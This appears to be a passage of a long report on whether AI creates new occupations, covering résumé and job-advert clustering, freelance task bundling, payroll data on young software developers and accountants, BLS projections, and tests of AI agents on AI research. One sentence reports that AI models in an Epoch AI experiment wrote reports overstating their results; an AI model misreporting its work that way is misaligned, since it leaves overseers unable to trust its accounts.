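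The data come from one company's customers, who are mostly looking for work. Nordfors accepts that academic researchers and start-up founders may be missing. Engineers whom recruiters approach directly may also be missing. Résumé builders often suggest phrases to their users, which could make the vocabulary look more uniform than it is. BOLD has an interest in showing that its résumés can track occupations, and outside researchers need its approval to check the results. The 22 AI terms describe software development, so the test provides little evidence about data annotators or about forward-deployed engineers, who also need to know a client's business.

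In his discussion, Nordfors sounds less certain than in his abstract and calls AI "a potential emerging occupation". He suggests that an official "AI Engineer" category might help create the occupation by naming the work of people who already share a vocabulary.

### Small clusters in job adverts

Job adverts show what employers want. In *Noise is Signal*, the independent researcher Shreyash Rawat studied 84,988 adverts from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. For each quarter, his software grouped adverts with similar descriptions into clusters of at least 30. Between 13 and 16 percent of adverts fitted no cluster. Analysts usually discard such adverts, but Rawat thought the first adverts for a new occupation would be among them, because too few employers would be advertising it to form a cluster.

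He found 412 small groups of similar adverts among the leftovers, and 87 of them, about a fifth, later grew into full clusters. He then scored each group on features such as how fast it was growing, whether its adverts asked for skills that O\*NET rarely lists, and whether adverts on different job sites asked for the same skills. Human reviewers agreed that 77 percent of the high-scoring groups were coherent new occupations.

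| Role, third quarter of 2024 | Adverts |
|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | 118 |
| Foundation model engineer | 94 |
| AI safety and alignment researcher | 87 |
| Agent systems engineer | 63 |

Foundation model engineers build the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. Together, the four roles accounted for 362 of the 15,368 adverts in that quarter, or 2.4 percent. Some other promising groups did not become distinct occupations. "AI solutions architect" was almost entirely one cloud company's title. Adverts for AI content moderators rose quickly, then collapsed within two quarters. Two more groups were ordinary machine-learning jobs described in new words.

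Rawat also tested the score on now-established occupations and found that it identified them two or three quarters before they formed clusters. One was DevOps, which he dates to the end of 2023, but in Nordfors's résumés every pair of DevOps terms was already linked in late 2022. So the date when a cluster appears probably depends partly on how many adverts the sample includes. Rawat counts data engineers as an established occupation, but Nordfors does not.

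Their results for AI are easier to reconcile. Employers may be asking for much the same skills while hiring people from many different occupations. This pattern could be the start of an occupation or a short-lived speciality.

### New combinations of familiar tasks

New kinds of work can also come from combining old tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) looked for such combinations on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if businesses believe AI creates work for freelancers.

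Researchers sorted the work requested in client posts into more than 400 standard tasks and studied 104,066 posts that asked for at least two of them. They called a pair of tasks uncommon if fewer than 200 posts had combined them before generative AI. In the average AI-related post, 8.4 percent of the pairs were uncommon, compared with 2.4 percent in other posts. A client might want one person to generate a video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics.

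In 98.6 percent of the uncommon task pairs in AI-related posts, both tasks were already familiar before generative AI. On this evidence, AI is combining existing freelance tasks in new ways much more than it is creating new activities. The 400 task categories are broad, though, and one is building chatbots and machine-learning models, so a new activity could be counted as an old one.

AI-related work on Upwork has spread across a wider range of tasks, whereas clients might be expected to settle on a typical set if an AI occupation were forming. The effective number of tasks, meaning the number of equally common tasks that would give the same concentration, rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025. Posted hourly rates for AI-related work were only about 1.5 percent higher than for other work in the same category and month, but fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher. Chin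 and colleagues conclude that clients are mainly buying larger projects. A scarce new skill would normally bring a higher rate, as Autor and colleagues found for new work in general, but comparing posts within a category misses any premium that the whole category earns.

People are also taking on work from each other's occupations. In an earlier OpenAI report cited by Chin and colleagues, 43.5 percent of the work-related ChatGPT messages that concerned a particular occupation's tasks were about an occupation other than the user's own. That would blur the boundaries between existing occupations without creating a distinct AI occupation.

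### New tasks inside old jobs

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers whether chatbots had given them new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* was first published in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, to take a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered, and the researchers matched their answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

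About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks even where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots. Where the employer encouraged chatbot use or provided tools or training, about 17 percent had. Some of the new tasks involved producing content, such as drafting and developing ideas. Others involved checking AI output for quality and compliance, or fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of AI.

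This is reinstatement, but it takes place within existing jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no change in earnings or hours, even among users with new tasks. Two years after the launch, they could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff, including young staff, at similar rates to other workplaces.

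Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and they moved into occupations that already existed, most often IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few switched to affect the average.

The survey answers depend on what each person considers a new task, and some might count using a chatbot to draft a kind of report they already wrote. Employers who promote chatbots may also reorganise work more quickly for other reasons. The survey took place before AI agents became common at work, so the share of workers with new tasks could be higher now. In Germany, tax advisers who expect more automation are also more likely to expect tasks such as prompt engineering and quality assurance to become part of tax advice, according to *Beliefs about Bots* (2025).

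### How an occupation gets onto the official list

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) groups jobs into occupations. According to *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a job is the set of activities one person performs, and an occupation is a group of jobs that share certain defining tasks. A "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse," for example, counts as a registered nurse. A committee of federal agencies, which BLS chairs, recommends changes to the classification, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides on them.

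To join the federal list of occupations, a new occupation must mainly involve work different enough from that of occupations already listed, and either BLS or the Census Bureau must be able to collect data on it. There is no minimum size, so a small occupation concentrated in a few industries may qualify. A larger one scattered across the economy may not, because its members would be hard to find in surveys. This could count against AI jobs that are spread thinly across banks, hospitals and shops. Household surveys also collect only a brief description of each person's duties, so the staff who classify the answers might not be able to tell an AI engineer from a software developer.

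The committee asks for evidence of much the same features that separate an occupation from a job title: the duties all the workers share, the tools they use, the training they need, and any licences, professional associations or unions they have. It also asks how many workers there are and which industries employ them. Not every occupation has every feature. Programmers, for example, have never needed a licence. The committee does not consider how important people think an occupation is or how many comments support it.

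### The 2028 revision

OMB began the current revision in June 2024 and closed the first round of comments that August. It invited proposals for new occupations but gave care workers as its example. In September 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025), the committee was still reviewing the comments and had not sent OMB its recommendations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* lists the publication date for the recommendations as "TBD". OMB plans to publish the final list in 2027, and agencies will start using it in 2028.

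The 2028 revision is badly timed for AI work, because the first round of comments closed only seven months after the AI vocabulary appeared in Nordfors's résumés, and before adverts for forward-deployed engineers took off in 2025. The public can comment again when the committee publishes its recommendations. After 2028, OMB intends to consider revisions every ten years, so an AI occupation that misses this list might not get a code until 2038. Agencies will release data under the 2028 codes only some time after 2028, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Computing had a similar delay, as the 1970 Census had only three titles for computer work about two decades after companies began selling computers.

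Other federal job descriptions, those in the O\*NET database, could change sooner. In June 2026 the Labor Department asked for ideas on modernising the database, according to NCDA, an association of careers advisers.

### Statistics without a code for AI jobs

Until AI jobs have their own occupation code, statisticians assign each worker to the closest existing occupation. They usually count an AI engineer as a software developer or a data scientist, and they put anyone who fits neither under "Computer Occupations, All Other". Nordfors cites a 2021 study from Georgetown's CSET that found AI work spread across 54 occupation codes.

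Counting AI engineers as software developers can hide both gains and losses. Suppose a company lays off 100 developers and hires 100 AI engineers. The official number of developers stays the same. If the company hires 150 AI engineers instead, the number rises by 50, and a reader might conclude that AI had not harmed ordinary programming. Growth in an existing occupation is therefore poor evidence that its traditional work is safe, or that a new occupation has appeared.

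The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* lists large language model engineers among the roles that the SOC omits or describes in too little detail. It argues that better codes would help communities design training programmes and workers see possible careers.

A new code would solve some of these problems but make it harder to compare the data with earlier years. If the 2028 list separates AI engineers from software developers, the recorded number of developers will drop in the first year of data, even if nobody has changed jobs. Analysts will have to estimate how many of the people previously counted as developers were AI engineers. The Census Bureau made a similar estimate when it applied its 2010 computing titles to people who had answered the 1970 Census.

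## Payroll data and official projections for programmers and accountants

Statisticians usually count AI engineers as software developers, so a boom in AI work should help raise the number of developers. In the United States that number is still rising, but it grew only 1.4 percent from 2024 to 2025, compared with about 4 percent a year between 2008 and 2018. There were 1,693,800 developers in 2024, according to O\*NET's *National Employment Trends*, and 1,717,800 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The two counts come from different rounds of estimates, so revisions could account for part of the slowdown.

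ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, while official figures show growth of about a quarter over roughly the same period. The gap could come from ADP's use of its own clients' payrolls or from its own method of sorting job titles into occupations.

### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

An employment total can also hide a change in who gets hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow workers of different ages from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers kept only firms with records for every month, because otherwise a client joining or leaving ADP would look like a change in employment. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. About 30 percent had no job title, and where possible the researchers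 filled the gap from the same person's records in other months. ADP helps fund the researchers' laboratory at Stanford and may review the paper, but only to protect confidential information.

They then ranked occupations by exposure, using a language model's ratings of how susceptible each task is to AI, and divided them into five groups. Developers, programmers, accountants and bookkeeping clerks fall in the most exposed fifth. Electricians and restaurant cooks are in the second-least exposed fifth.

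Exposure to AI has made little difference to employment across all ages. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a shortfall of 19 percent, meaning that employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

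The gap shrinks quickly with age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was 5 points among those aged 26 to 30, which could be chance, and there was hardly any among people over 35.

Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Young programmers who had jobs were therefore no more likely to lose them than before, but those looking for work had a harder time finding it.

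### What happened to developers and accountants

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results every month, tracks developers separately. In October 2026 it showed that since ChatGPT's release, employment had fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. Total employment in the occupation can therefore keep growing while fewer beginners enter it.

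Pay has not followed Autor and Thompson's theory. They reasoned that AI takes over the expert part of a junior engineer's job, which should lower junior pay and might raise junior employment. So far junior employment has fallen, and for a while after ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid juniors, which would raise the average pay of those who remained. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

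The dashboard charts only four occupations by age, and accounting isn't one of them, but there is some indirect evidence. Anthropic, which sells the AI system Claude, publishes an index of the work people use Claude for. It separates conversations in which the user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, from those in which the user works with Claude to, say, improve a draft or check a calculation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations with a high share of handed-over tasks. A share one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percent at ages 22 to 25 and less than 1 percent at ages 41 to 49. Accountants and auditors are among the highest-scoring occupations on this measure.

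This is only weak evidence that young accountants are also losing openings, because the average for a group of occupations may not hold for any one of them. Accounting was also losing people for reasons that predate AI, such as its falling share of business graduates, so a drop among young accountants would be hard to attribute to AI.

The difference by age may arise because beginners and experienced workers know different things. New graduates mostly have codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, which language models have also learned from. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge from practice, such as a sense of which client's figures to distrust. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. The result for young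 workers disappears when the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, so it may partly reflect a trend among graduates.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and schooling

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Firms hire less when borrowing costs more, and beginners are the easiest hires to skip. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from another Stanford institute, cites two papers which find that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after rates began rising but before ChatGPT's release.

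Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low exposure to AI. They also compared occupations that were equally sensitive to interest rates. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Occupations compared at the same level of | Gap |
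|---|---|
| Nothing (simple comparison) | −17.9 (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) |
| Working from home | −15.2 (4.6) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. But its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened in offices. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the cause, since the gap kept widening until mid-2026 even after rates stabilised and then fell.

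Over-hiring is the other common explanation. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and some fall was bound to follow. But that gain had disappeared by November 2022, and their employment then fell by about another 17 points relative to the least exposed. The gap barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, and it shrank from 19 points to 17 when they excluded technology firms (in a slightly different sample).

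AI-exposed jobs have the same problem even when developers are left out, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't come entirely from technology companies. But it doesn't show that AI caused the problem for developers. Software companies could still have cut junior jobs because they had hired too many people, or because a 2022 tax change stopped them from deducting the cost of writing software immediately.

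Adjusting for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell from 18 points to 9, and with all three adjustments it could easily be due to chance. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which could explain part of the gap. But AI is best at the kind of work people go to college to learn, so this comparison may also remove part of AI's own effect. The researchers treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

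Two more checks test the size of the fall. The Census Bureau's large annual household survey shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in ADP's data. The two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points, in professional services, information and finance, where much software and accounting work is done. The researchers also compared workers inside the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that changes a whole firm at once. In the August 2025 version of the paper, this comparison put the fall for the most exposed fifth at about 11 percent. With the latest data and improved data processing, it gives about 5 percent, which is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up.

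The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that, with the fullest adjustments, the falls become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier ones probably had other causes. This is plausible, because the AI systems of early 2023 could do little of a junior developer's job unaided. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in software since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the fall it caused. In its August announcement of the paper, the lab says it does not know whether the trend will speed up, level off or reverse.

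### Adverts and firms that buy AI

SIEPR's brief is more positive about software developers. Online adverts for their jobs grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026, according to the job site Indeed. The brief also cites Federal Reserve research which found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. Among firms that bought AI services for business use, employment rose 10 percent over the next two years, with the growth concentrated in those that spent the most per employee.

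The 10 percent comes from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Its customers are disproportionately technology firms, and a company that is already expanding has more money for new tools, so hiring may have led to AI spending instead of the reverse. Job adverts are also hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI, by making adverts easier to write, can lead employers to post jobs they have less intention of filling. The job site Indeed also earns money from adverts.

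None of this contradicts the payroll results, because neither source separates beginners from experienced staff. A software company could, for example, advertise for ten senior developers, buy AI tools for all of them, grow by 10 percent and hire no graduates. The BLS records of jobs gained and lost, which show no detectable effect of AI exposure, don't separate workers by age either.

Some junior jobs may have moved to places that ADP's records don't cover. The sample has very few firms with under ten employees. It also has no start-ups founded after 2021, because it includes only firms with a continuous record since then. By LinkedIn's figures, most new AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers are in their twenties, and some of them probably work at young companies. But the research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests that start-ups built around AI tend to be smaller and to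 employ more senior people, so they are unlikely to account for all the missing junior jobs. The results were similar when the researchers included firms that joined or left ADP.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer experienced people later

A fall in junior hiring takes years to affect the supply of experienced people. Suppose the software industry hires 1,000 juniors a year, who need five years to become experienced and then work for another thirty. Its workforce settles at 5,000 juniors and 30,000 experienced engineers. If the industry then permanently cut junior hiring to 800 a year, the number of experienced engineers would not start to fall for five years.

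| Years after the cut | Juniors | Experienced engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 29,000 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 35 | 4,000 | 24,000 |

For the first five years, the industry's number of experienced engineers stays the same, and its total workforce shrinks by only 3 percent. Then it loses 200 experienced engineers a year. If employers notice the shortage in the twentieth year and go back to hiring 1,000 juniors, the first of them will take five more years to become experienced. The figures are invented, but any occupation that people learn on the job has a similar delay.

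No single company has much reason to prevent this, since it can hire engineers that others have trained. But as Autor and Thompson point out, not every firm can do that.

The supply of beginners is also shrinking. American enrolment in computing degrees fell in autumn 2026, and most of the students who chose another subject that year would have graduated around 2030. They may have been reacting to the weak market for juniors, though enrolment figures alone don't show why. If junior hiring recovers before 2030, employers could find too few graduates, which would raise starting pay and might draw students back.

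AI could prevent the shortage of experienced engineers by helping beginners learn faster, in which case the occupation would continue with a shorter apprenticeship. SIEPR cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI coding assistant finished a task 56 percent faster, and the less experienced ones gained most. AI might instead take over experienced engineers' work before the shortage arrives. Programming would then no longer follow its earlier pattern, in which demand for experienced programmers grew for decades after compilers arrived.

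### Official projections to 2035

In *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that total employment will grow by 5.9 million, or 3.5 percent, between 2025 and 2035. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations is projected to grow by 7.3 percent. BLS projects growth of 34.6 percent for data scientists, an occupation that includes many people who build AI, and 21.8 percent for computer and information research scientists. It expects both to be in demand to develop and improve AI and other digital tools.

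The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that the number of software developers will grow by 10 percent from 2025 to 2035, to 1,892,600. Its reasons include new software for AI and robotics, and more spending on security. The projected growth is sharply lower than in earlier rounds, which put it at 17.9 percent for 2023 to 2033 and 16 percent for 2024 to 2034. The 2024 to 2034 projection would have meant 1,961,400 developers in 2034, about 69,000 more than BLS now expects in 2035. BLS adds new data every year, so weaker recent hiring could explain the cut, whether or not AI caused the slowdown.

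Programmers, whom BLS still counts separately, continue to decline. The projection for 2024 to 2034 was a fall of 6 percent.

BLS projects that office and administrative support, which includes bookkeeping, billing and payroll clerks, will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other major occupational group. It attributes part of the loss to AI and other automation. It projects that developers will gain 174,700 jobs, less than a quarter of the number lost in office and administrative support. Projected healthcare job growth makes up for the clerical losses, much as the McKinsey researchers expected.

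The developer figure also depends on new people continuing to enter the occupation. BLS projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and software testers, many of them to replace people who retire or move to other work. Over ten years that is more than a million openings, while total employment is projected to grow by 185,400 jobs. If employers keep cutting back on beginners, they will have trouble filling that many openings.

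### What the projections assume

These figures can't show whether AI will break the historical pattern, because BLS assumes the pattern will hold. It first projects the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. It then assumes full employment in the final year, so that everyone who wants work has it, apart from people briefly between jobs. Finally, it divides the jobs among industries and occupations. If AI eliminated five million office jobs, this method would still put nearly all those workers in other jobs.

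BLS also assumes that productivity will grow at roughly its historical rate. According to its technical note, if AI made workers in every industry more productive by the same amount, projected output would be higher but projected employment would be the same. Larger gains in software or accounting than elsewhere would change the number of jobs in those fields. BLS could include such gains but has no data from which to estimate them. It adjusts for new technology only where there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. BLS acknowledges in the note that its method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

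BLS based its projection of 10 percent growth for developers on how past technology affected jobs. Whether AI will affect jobs the same way is the question in dispute, so the projection isn't evidence that AI creates programming jobs. The projections are more useful as a baseline. If there are far fewer than 1.89 million developers in 2035, the historical pattern will not have held, and AI will be the first explanation to consider.

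### Occupations once thought at risk

In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel checked how earlier warnings about automation had turned out. He collected 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs robots and AI would take, including truck drivers, translators, loan officers and programmers. One widely cited forecast was that 47 percent of all American jobs were at risk.

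Handel found that employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8 percent that BLS had projected. He concludes that the result gives no reason to suspect that BLS systematically underestimates job losses. But the totals match because errors in the projections cancelled out. Occupations largely unaffected by earlier computing grew by 13.9 percent, against a projection of 8.7 percent. Those that computers had already affected, which most resemble today's office jobs, grew by 2.7 percent, against a projection of 7.1 percent.

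Handel's tables also include software engineers, as BLS then called developers, which makes it possible to check everyone who wrote software for a living.

| Occupation | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Software engineers, applications | +34.0% | +83.4% |
| Software engineers, systems software | +30.4% | +6.7% |
| The three together | +21.2% | +20.9% |
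| Tax preparers | +2.9% | −9.7% |

BLS predicted the combined number of programmers and software engineers to within about 4,000 people out of 1.6 million, but it was badly wrong about each occupation. Relabelling, which moves people between titles without changing the total, probably explains some of those errors. The BLS's 1974 forecast was too low for programmers and systems analysts combined. The combined figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to learn to program.

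Of Handel's cases, tax preparers are the closest to accountants. Software that lets people do their own taxes was already widely available in the early 2000s, yet February employment in tax preparation firms, when their work peaks, rose from 163,000 in 2001 to 238,000 in 2009. It fell back to 167,000 by 2019. An observer in 2009 could have concluded that the software had not reduced employment. Handel expects accountants to be better protected than tax preparers because accountants' work is more varied.

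His evidence ends in 2019, before language models could do much office work, so we can learn more from it about how fast older technology spread than about what AI can do. The decline was often very slow. Data entry keyers do much the same work as the keypunch operators before them. In 1999, decades after terminals began to let other workers type in their own data, the country still had 520,000 keyers. By 2018 it had 175,000.

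## Tests of AI on AI-related work

When FORTRAN made programs cheaper, demand for them grew, and this created jobs because people still had to write them. If AI can do most of the work of building and adapting AI systems, demand for those systems may grow just as fast but create far fewer jobs. Several organisations have published tests of AI on this kind of work since July 2026.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

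The largest set of figures comes from OpenAI, which sells coding agents and so has an interest in showing that they work. Its report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finished, without human intervention, the research tasks that staff gave them.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

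Nobody timed people doing the same tasks. A September report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the company's method at the time, which it had updated by November. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents may well do worst on those tasks, in which case the success rates would be too high.

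OpenAI's staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks writing code to serve finished models to users. If a team gives agents equal numbers of both, the average success rate is 52 percent. If it then hands over three monitoring tasks for every serving task, the average rises to 65.5 percent, although the agents are no better than before. Some of the improvement since March could have come about this way, as OpenAI also warns, and its figures don't show how much is due to better models.

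In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

Agents have already taken over some AI-related work at OpenAI. Several teams there used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer people also post questions in one of the main internal support channels. Helping researchers use AI infrastructure is work that exists only because of AI, so this is a small example of machines taking over a new task soon after it appeared. The evidence comes from one company's account, and the staff involved moved on to improving other systems.

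Agents also cost a lot to run. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is well over twice the median advertised salary for members of technical staff at AI companies. The comparison is rough because OpenAI pays less than list price for its own computing. Still, it suggests that staff account for a smaller share of the cost of AI research than they used to, and the smaller that share is, the less employment grows when research gets cheaper.

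### Less human time for the same result

A direct way to see whether AI is taking over a task is to measure how much human time the same task takes with each new model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

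The human time needed for this result therefore fell by about 45 percent between two models. Random assignment makes this better evidence than OpenAI's figures, because the participants did not choose the task. But the test covered only one task, with an obvious measure of success (running time), and agents do best on that kind of work.

Anthropic's index shows a similar result. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad request while a person supervised. The index relies partly on ratings that Claude produced, and Anthropic sells Claude.

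### Research that needs new ideas

Agents do much worse when nobody has told them what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose it because the models being tested had never seen it. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent methods.

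Testing a model against one method is narrow, since the model might fail to match that method and still find something useful elsewhere. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked them to write papers good enough for a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table have drifted from what a model expects. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for computing and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the results.

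The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for practical matters such as credentials, a software bug and a longer deadline. Nine of 11 collaborators on the study had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

Both papers failed, and the authors scored them two and one on a scale from one to six. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to those the authors had tried first, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents had spent less than half of their model budget when they finished.

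The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are a small sample, though a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. AI companies have released stronger models since.

These failures protect few jobs, because only a small group of people invent training methods, mostly at the few companies that train leading models. Most people who build AI for a living do engineering, the kind of work the agents completed without help. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving results on a known measure, which agents are already good at.

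### What became of prompt engineering

Prompt engineering was the best-known new AI job of 2023, and its history shows how quickly a model can learn a skill. Early language models were very sensitive to the wording of prompts. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised one model's score on a test from about 18 to 79 percent. People who knew such tricks were in short supply, and in early 2023 Anthropic advertised a prompt engineering job paying up to $335,000 a year.

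Software could already find such phrases too. Also in 2022, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues had a language model propose many wordings and keep the one that scored best. With that wording, the model scored 82 percent on the same test, slightly better than with the human-written one. From 2024, developers trained models to reason step by step without being prompted, and the phrase lost most of its value.

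The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Indeed searches for prompt engineer jobs rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30. It also cited a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, in which prompt engineer ranked second to last among the new roles companies were considering. Searches reflect job seekers' curiosity, so they probably exaggerate both the rise and the fall. Employers were still advertising the job in late 2024, when it was the most common of the new AI roles that *Noise is Signal* found.

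Prompt writing has survived as one part of jobs with other names, such as AI engineer, marketer and tax adviser, much as data entry outlived the keypunch operator. AI-related freelance work on Upwork pays hardly more per hour than similar work without AI, which suggests that this kind of skill no longer earns much extra.

### What became of simple labelling

Data annotators have a longer history. Between 2007 and 2010, researchers building ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures used to train image-recognition systems, paid almost 49,000 online workers to check what each picture showed. The work needed patience and good eyesight but little training, and it paid badly. In 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

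In Meta's Segment Anything project, published in 2023, a model took over the work of labeling images in stages. At first, annotators outlined objects in pictures with some help from the model. The developers retrained it on the results, and as it improved, the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. Next, the model drew high-confidence outlines and people outlined the objects it had missed. In the last stage, the model worked alone, producing more than 99 percent of the 1.1 billion outlines in the finished collection.

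Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, sort tweets and news articles by topic and viewpoint. ChatGPT matched the answers of trained research assistants more often than the workers did, by about 25 percentage points on average, and cost roughly a thirtieth as much.

Annotation has nevertheless grown, and it accounts for most of the new AI jobs that LinkedIn counts. Much of the better-paid work has moved to subject specialists. Once a model can label a tweet, its developer needs people who can judge whether a legal argument or a chemistry solution is right. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had laid off about 500 general annotators while planning to increase its number of specialists tenfold. Mercor, which recruits such specialists for AI developers, put their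 average pay that year at about $85 an hour, though it has an interest in advertising high pay.

Simple tasks disappeared from many projects, and different people came to hold the same job title. A Kenyan worker who labelled text for $2 an hour cannot easily take a job grading chemistry answers. The specialists' jobs may not be secure either, because each set of answers they grade helps to train models that need less grading of that kind.

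### Whether checking grows with output

If agents do the building, people may end up checking it, and a small calculation shows how much work that could be. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and she does it herself if the agent fails. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* assumes that checking an agent's attempt takes a fifth as long as doing the task, which here is 36 minutes. The success rates are OpenAI's, with 100 percent added for comparison.

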